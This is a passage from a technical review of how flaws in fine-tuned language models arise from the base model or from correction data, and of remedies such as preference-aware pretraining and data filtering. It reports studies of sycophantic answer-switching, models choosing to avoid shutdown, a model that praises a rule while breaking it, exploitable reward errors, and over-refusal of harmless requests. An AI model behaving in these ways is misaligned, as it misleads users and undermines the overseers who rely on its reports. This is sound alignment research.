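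Steed and colleagues also replaced the pretrained base with a randomly initialised network. Its gaps in accuracy across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model, so the fine-tuning data could produce nearly the same pattern on their own.

However, changing the fine-tuning data didn't easily fix the pretrained model. Balancing the number of men's and women's biographies had almost no effect. In a second task, flagging toxic comments, the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned certain groups of people. The randomly initialised network then lost its original pattern of bias against those groups, but the pretrained one kept it (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). The pretrained network seems to have relied on associations from pretraining once the new data no longer covered these groups.

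Salman and colleagues found similar limits to balanced data. They started with a face classifier that tended to label men as old and women as young. Retraining its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women didn't remove the bias. For the planted yellow square, spreading squares evenly across the new training pictures removed the bias when every layer was retrained, but not when only the last layer was.

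Fine-tuning data can also matter more than the base model when the flaw concerns opinions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on two sets of demonstrations, WildChat and Alpaca, and tracked their positions on topics such as immigration. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot that tended to give neutral answers. Training a small Llama model on it raised the neutral share of the model's answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the neutral share by 1 point and the share supporting immigration by 15.

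Later preference training on a standard dataset usually changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in such datasets express nearly the same values, so training on them provides little signal to change a model's positions. Preference training did change the models' positions when they used a dataset they had built with a clear difference in values between the preferred and rejected responses.

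Differences in how well the fine-tuning data covered each flaw probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. The biographies contained many direct examples of the relevant occupations, and WildChat contained answers on contested topics. By contrast, the new image tasks contained no yellow squares, and general instruction data may contain few examples that bear on cognitive biases. Inheritance is therefore likely to vary by flaw, even within one model.

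### Telling inherited flaws from introduced ones

The tests give different patterns for different origins.

| Test | Inherited flaw | Flaw introduced by the correction data | Flaw that depends on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the base | Flaw present | Little or no flaw | Little or no flaw |
| Swap the base | Flaw changes | Flaw stays | Flaw changes |
| Swap the correction data | Flaw stays unless the new data correct it | Flaw changes | Flaw may change |
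| Add more of the same data | Flaw shrinks or levels off | Flaw grows or levels off | Either is possible |
| Slope on the base's log-odds | Well above zero | Near zero | Near zero |

The biases that were nearly absent from the OLMo and T5 bases belong in the last column. A developer who measured only the base would have wrongly concluded that the base had no influence on them.

A preference for long answers is an example of a flaw introduced by fine-tuning. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier work in which people chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data linked length to reward much more strongly. More of the same data wouldn't remove this flaw. To confirm its origin, a developer could retrain on pairs in which the longer response wins half the time.

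Fine-tuning may also contribute more to flattery than it seems. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often models switched from the right answer without the cue to the suggested wrong answer with it. The Llama base switched 11 times and its tuned version about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the base switched less than 5% as often as the tuned version.

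A weak base model could have a low count of switches because it got fewer questions right without the cue, leaving it fewer chances to switch. Gupta and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of the cue's influence in the models' internal activations. The signal was several times weaker in the base models, which supports their view that alignment tuning largely shapes this flaw. But they measured single-letter answers, and a base model whose quiz answers don't change with a hint could still flatter users in conversation.

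Favouritism between countries seems to follow a similar pattern. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven models on invented international disputes. Qwen 2.5's base was close to neutral towards China, at −0.15 in log-odds, while its chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven bases as nearly neutral, though this includes scores as low as −0.73, or about 2 to 1 against China. The comparison shows the preference appeared after pretraining, but the study didn't vary the post-training data to find out what caused it.

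Other political biases seem to start earlier. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that models' positions correlate strongly with those in their training data. The correlation was present in most base models and persisted through post-training. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and concluded that alignment training left the model's partisan structure intact. These findings are compatible with those of Bladon and Bent, who accept that a base model may have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out.

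A flaw introduced by the correction data can look inherited. Many preference datasets contain responses written by Llama, Qwen or Gemma models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models trained on such data may reward the recognisable styles of the models that wrote the responses. If a tuned Llama model prefers Llama-like answers, the preference may come from its base, its correction data or both. Training a base from another family on the same data would separate the two sources.

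### Mistakes that can spoil the tests

Tokenisers divide text differently, so the same answer can be one token for one model and two for another. When Bladon and Bent looked up only the plain tokens "A" and "B", Yi's chat model appeared to give almost no probability to either answer. They fixed this by adding up the probabilities of variants, such as an "A" with a space before it, and by starting the model's response with an opening bracket. Gupta and colleagues avoided the problem by using the same tokeniser for the base and tuned versions of each model. For longer responses, *One Bias After Another* divides log-probabilities by the text's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser.

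A base model that has already been instruction-tuned can pass on flaws from that tuning. Christian and colleagues and Murthy and colleagues both started their training runs from instruction-tuned models, so the runs alone can't show that a difference began in pretraining. Christian and colleagues also found a similar split in the pretrained versions, which is better evidence that the difference began there.

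Even a model released as a base may not be purely pretrained. Qwen 2.5's base switched to suggested wrong answers about 5,580 times, more often than its tuned version. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, but can't tell whether this explains the result. Bladon and Bent set aside the GLM 4 base for a similar reason, after finding that it had much stronger preferences than the other bases and that post-training reduced them.

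Results from only a few base models or training runs are hard to generalise. A difference between one Llama model and one Gemma model shows only that those two differ. Bladon and Bent tested seven model families, and in six of them post-training moved the model's view of China in the direction they expected from the developer's country. If both directions were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided would occur 12.5% of the time. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores also varied between random seeds, in some cases from near zero to much higher values, so a developer should repeat each combination several times and compare averages.

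Narrow prompts can hide a flaw or exaggerate it. In Bladon and Bent's tests, Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on favouring France when asked in English and 0.45 when asked in French. The English score is less reliable because only 9% of the model's probability went to the two permitted answers. Christian and colleagues tested the public reward models with 54 prompts but tracked the gap in their own training runs with only one, about the greatest thing ever, so the estimate of 100,000 pairs depends on that question.

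Different measures of the same bias can also give conflicting results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined five reward models in depth, and the one that showed the least bias on one dataset had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on another. A developer should test for a flaw using several wordings, ask the question in reverse, and include every language and setting in which the flaw would matter.

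## Removing a flaw that the correction leaves in place

The right remedy depends on why the flaw survived, and the wrong one can make it worse. For example, when the reward model shares the base model's error, weakening the penalty for departing from the base makes flawed answers more common. A developer should find out why a flaw remained before loosening any constraint.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

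The easiest check is to have experts label about a hundred pairs of answers that differ only in the flaw, then see whether the reward model ranks them correctly. If it doesn't, weakening the penalty won't help. If it does, the developer can count the relevant pairs in the correction data. The developer can also train the model on a handful of flawed examples with no penalty. If the model still gets those examples wrong, it probably can't represent the correction.

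| Why the flaw remains | How to recognise this | Remedy | Main cost | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correction data don't cover it | Few or no relevant examples | Targeted queries | Expert labelling, and finding the right prompts | The flaw shrinks on new prompts of the same kind |
| The pull towards the base is too strong | The flaw keeps shrinking as relevant data grow | A weaker penalty, or more relevant data | Lost strengths and more noise | The remaining share falls as predicted and other skills hold up |
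| The correction class is too narrow | The flaw persists even on the training examples | A higher-rank adapter, more trainable layers or a missing feature | More data and more forgetting | Errors fall on the training examples, then on new ones |
| The reward ignores the flaw or shares the error | The reward model fails on expert-labelled pairs | A reward model built on a different base, or a program that checks answers | Another model to train, with errors of its own | The new reward ranks the expert pairs correctly |
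| The base counts as well as the reward | The reward is right, but the slope on the base's log-odds is near 1 | A fitted residual, or a lower weight on the base | A lower weight also weakens good tendencies | Answers match the intended shares |
| The flaw returns after later training, or nobody can cover it | Repairs work at first and then wear off | A changed base | Pretraining again, or the flaws of another base | The flaw stays small after identical fine-tuning and after further unrelated training |

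Several causes can apply at once, and a flaw that levels off as the data grow doesn't show which of them are responsible.

Targeted queries can work with few examples. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that chose a cheaper crew over the one the charter required. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time.

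The other 98% of the examples fitted either motive, so only those 164 could train the model to follow one over the other. A developer should therefore count the examples that separate the flawed answer from the right one, rather than all the examples on the same topic. A few bad labels could remove a good tendency just as easily.

Allowing fine-tuning to learn a larger class of corrections makes a repair possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of a model's parameters, even though all of them were trainable. The paper itself found that clusters of problematic vocabulary in the output layers of base models persisted through preference training. A developer who replaces a small adapter with full fine-tuning therefore has to measure the flaw again.

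### Reward models from different bases

If the base model counts twice, a developer can fit a residual, weight the base separately from randomness, or use the conditional method of Xiao and colleagues. Christian and colleagues point out that changing the regularisation addresses only half the problem, since the reward model has inherited biases too. Building the reward model on a different base addresses those inherited biases.

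In the earlier example with $\beta=0.2$, the tuned model gave the flawed answer 90% of the time with a reward model that had inherited the error, and 18% of the time with an accurate one. Suppose the developer has both reward models but doesn't know which is right, and so averages their scores. This halves the error, and the tuned model gives the flawed answer 59% of the time. Finding out which reward model is wrong and using only the other would lower that to 18%.

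The pairs on which the two reward models disagree most are good ones to send to experts. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two base models can share an error. In experiments by Christian and colleagues, Gemma and Qwen both favoured words of communion more than Llama did. A developer worried about too much emphasis on communion would therefore learn little by comparing a Gemma reward model with a Qwen one.

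### Repairing the health assistant

The fine-tuning data didn't cover the dose-unit error, and a reward model built on the same base probably can't recognise it. The developer needs dose questions in the affected language and a pharmacist to label the answers. A program that checks units against a drug reference would be better, because even a hundred unanimous comparisons left a strong preference for the wrong unit partly in place under the earlier ridge penalty.

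Suppose the base model favours the right unit by nine to one and the developer wants 10,000 to one. The log-odds must rise by about 7, so with $\beta=0.2$ the program has to give the right unit a reward 1.4 points higher than the wrong one. The developer then needs to test the result on new questions. About 3,000 correct answers in a row would show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%.

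Some of the training pairs covered **the value tilt**, but the pull left half of it in place. About 2,850 relevant pairs would cut the remaining share to 5%. Before using them, the developer should check the reward model for the same tilt and decide what balance of values the assistant should have.

Flattery was well covered but survived because the tuned model's behavior depended on the base model as well as the reward. Either fitting a residual or lowering $\beta$ from 1 to one third would cut flattery from 73% to 27%, the rate that people's choices implied. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.2 would cut it to 5%, but the same setting applies to everything else the model does.

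### The cost of loosening the pull

Suppose the same base correctly warns about a dangerous combination of medicines 95% of the time, a log-odds of 3. The reward model has a small error here, scoring a reassuring answer without the warning 0.5 points higher than one with it, because labellers liked reassurance. The table shows what happens to flattery and the warnings in this constructed case.

| Setting | Flattering answers | Correct warnings |
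|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 73% | 92% |
| $\beta=1/3$ | 27% | 82% |
| $\beta=0.2$ | 5% | 62% |
| $\beta=0.1$ | under 0.1% | 12% |
| $\beta=1$, half weight on the base | 50% | 73% |
| $\beta=1$, with a 4-point penalty for flattery | 5% | 92% |

$\beta$ has to be at least 0.62 to keep correct warnings at 90% or more, but about 0.2 or less to cut flattery to 5%, so no single value does both. Halving the weight on the base doesn't solve the problem either, because the warnings come from the base.

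The targeted penalty works because it changes the odds of flattery without affecting the warnings. This requires a scorer that responds only to flattery. If it scored the warning as mild flattery and applied a quarter of the penalty, correct warnings would fall to 82%.

The developer could also fix the reward model's error about warnings, but only after finding it. A strong pull towards the base partly protects against reward errors that nobody has noticed, so weakening that pull makes them easier to exploit during training.

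Tests on tasks like those in the training data can miss the damage. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) followed a robot policy through 30,000 steps of fine-tuning. Success on such tasks rose almost throughout, but success on less familiar tasks rose and then fell, roughly in step with a measure of how much structure from pretraining had survived. The comparison covered only six checkpoints, but it suggests that a developer should test abilities that the correction data doesn't cover, both before and after loosening the pull toward the base model.

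*Replay*, which mixes some earlier training data into the new data, can protect strengths the developer knows about. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, further trained several chat models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When they mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the share stayed at about 2%.

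### Changing the base

Developers can also deal with a flaw before fine-tuning starts. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies which found that behaviour learned in pretraining is hard to remove in post-training. The three main ways to change what the base model learns are to score the pretraining text, remove some of it, or add to it.

#### Pretraining with preference signals

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried five ways of using preference scores during pretraining to reduce toxic text, leaks of personal data and badly formatted code. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens.

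*Conditional training* gave the best balance between these goals and general ability. An automatic scorer marks each sentence or line of the training text as good or bad, the model learns to predict text that follows each mark, and users then generate text after the "good" mark. By Bayes' rule, this changes the log-odds of two responses to

$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid\text{good})}{p(y_2\mid\text{good})}=\log\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}+\log\frac{P(\text{good}\mid y_1)}{P(\text{good}\mid y_2)}.$$

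The last term acts as a correction, with the whole pretraining corpus as its data. If the scorer marks 95% of clean sentences as good but only 5% of toxic ones, the odds of toxic text fall by a factor of 19. A scorer that can't distinguish milligrams from micrograms leaves the dose-unit error unchanged.

Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and roughly matched ordinary pretraining on most tests of language ability, though it did worse on writing code. Filtering out low-scoring text also reduced the unwanted behaviour, but it significantly reduced ability on two of the three tasks.

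Korbak and colleagues also compared conditional training throughout pretraining with normal pretraining that switched to conditional training near the end. For personal data, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with it for only the last 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 with it for only the last 330 million. The models that started later also saw less scored text, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of starting early from that of having more feedback. The models were also tiny by current standards.

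#### Filtering the pretraining data

The best evidence for filtering pretraining data comes from work on keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8–9% of the total. A milder version passed flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining to a small classifier, which restored about half of them. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

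The researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability in the filtered models. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, while earlier defences added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying such information.

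In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such hazards fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Scores on harmless tests didn't fall significantly. The researchers left open how much of the lost knowledge later fine-tuning could restore.

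A classifier based on a large model was the best filter on artificial test documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained with no filtering.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. The removed subject was medicine, and a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters needed about 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered one on it. This filter would badly damage the health assistant. A model that confuses dose units needs more correct medical text.

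Filtering can also make behaviour worse. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues gave safety training to several models with 1.7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on ordinary mathematics problems. Almost no harmful requests succeeded with any of the models after the safety training, but the success rates differed widely between models after the mathematics fine-tuning.

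| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning tags in harmful text | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues think the model trained on only the safest text did worse because it had never learned to handle harmful material. Using the warning tags only in fine-tuning left the rate at about 30%, so adding them earlier seems to have mattered.

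The full method matched ordinary pretraining on standard tests of ability. In one test, Maini and colleagues found no overall increase in refusals of harmless requests, though they mention a modest effect elsewhere. When Minder and colleagues tested the released model, it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, about twice as many as their own models. Using their post-training data cut this to 17.3%, but the model then complied with harmful requests more often.

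#### Adding documents about good behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether models learn how an AI should behave by training on stories and articles about AI. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and acted well. They then asked each model to choose between a good action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown.

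The base model without the documents chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the one with them 9%. Removing most text about AI reduced the rate only to 31%. The rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them after identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by 2–4 percentage points.

The documents described situations like those in the questions, which may explain some of this improvement. But the base model's rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents. They didn't test reinforcement learning, and they pretrained each model only once, using about 20,000 GPU hours per run.

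The documents can be added late in pretraining. In one comparison, adding them throughout pretraining gave a rate of 13.2% after post-training, while adding them only in the last 1% gave 15.2%. Minder and colleagues found a larger benefit from starting early. In about 10% of pretraining documents, they inserted short first-person comments in which the future assistant judged the text against a written set of values. They trained some models on these comments throughout pretraining and others only in *midtraining*, the final stage.

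When both versions had 3 billion parameters and the same post-training, the early version followed the written values better and made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The late version did no better on the dilemmas than a model without the comments, though it was at least as good at resisting harmful requests. The early version's lead on the dilemmas was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in a smaller model trained on less data.

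Raising the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% hardly changed the results on the dilemmas or the written values. However, the early comments helped with the dilemmas only if the post-training answers resembled them in style and content. A developer who changes the base model may therefore have to change the fine-tuning data to match.

### Whether broad post-training is enough

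Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) give one reason to change what a model learns before fine-tuning in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on identical examples. The models generalised to different values depending on the specification. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a later experiment in which two of these models were trained further on unrelated, harmless data. The model that had been trained on the extra documents lost much less of its trained behaviour, though this was a single run.

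*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) provides the best evidence that post-training can outweigh such documents. OpenAI researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, using documents about good behaviour in one run and bad behaviour in another. They then gave both models reasoning training but no safety training. The models still differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, but not consistently in realistic conversations. On average across tests as agents, neither differed significantly from a model trained without the documents.

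Scores on nearly all the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, even though the training targeted mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI's researchers caution that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that documents added earlier might have a more lasting effect.

In the charter experiments, fine-tuning alone taught every rule that the examples demonstrated. The charter documents helped with rules the examples left out, but only partly. GLM-4.5-Air followed those rules 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. In another Gemma model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning but only 8 with reinforcement learning. However, Baines and colleagues mostly used one run per setting, and they cite work at Anthropic in which the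 benefits of similar documents survived reinforcement learning.

Their results also show that a developer can't check a repair by asking the model about its values. After training that included the 2% of conflicting examples, the model usually chose the cheaper crew, but it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, found that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on conversations instilled traits robustly, including in situations unlike the training data. Gemini 3 Flash is much more capable than most of the models in these experiments.

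It is therefore sensible to use post-training to repair a flaw that the developer can name and cover with examples. The evidence for changing the base model is stronger when the aim is to keep knowledge out of it, or when other people will fine-tune it later. Results so far conflict on values in situations for which nobody can provide demonstrations, and the least encouraging results come from the training most like that of frontier models.

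A developer can sometimes change the base without pretraining a new one. Before fine-tuning the health assistant, the developer could compare several existing bases on a few hundred pairs of correct and incorrect dose units in every language the service uses. This comparison takes very little work, but the base that does best on doses could have a larger value tilt, so the developer would have to measure the other flaws again.
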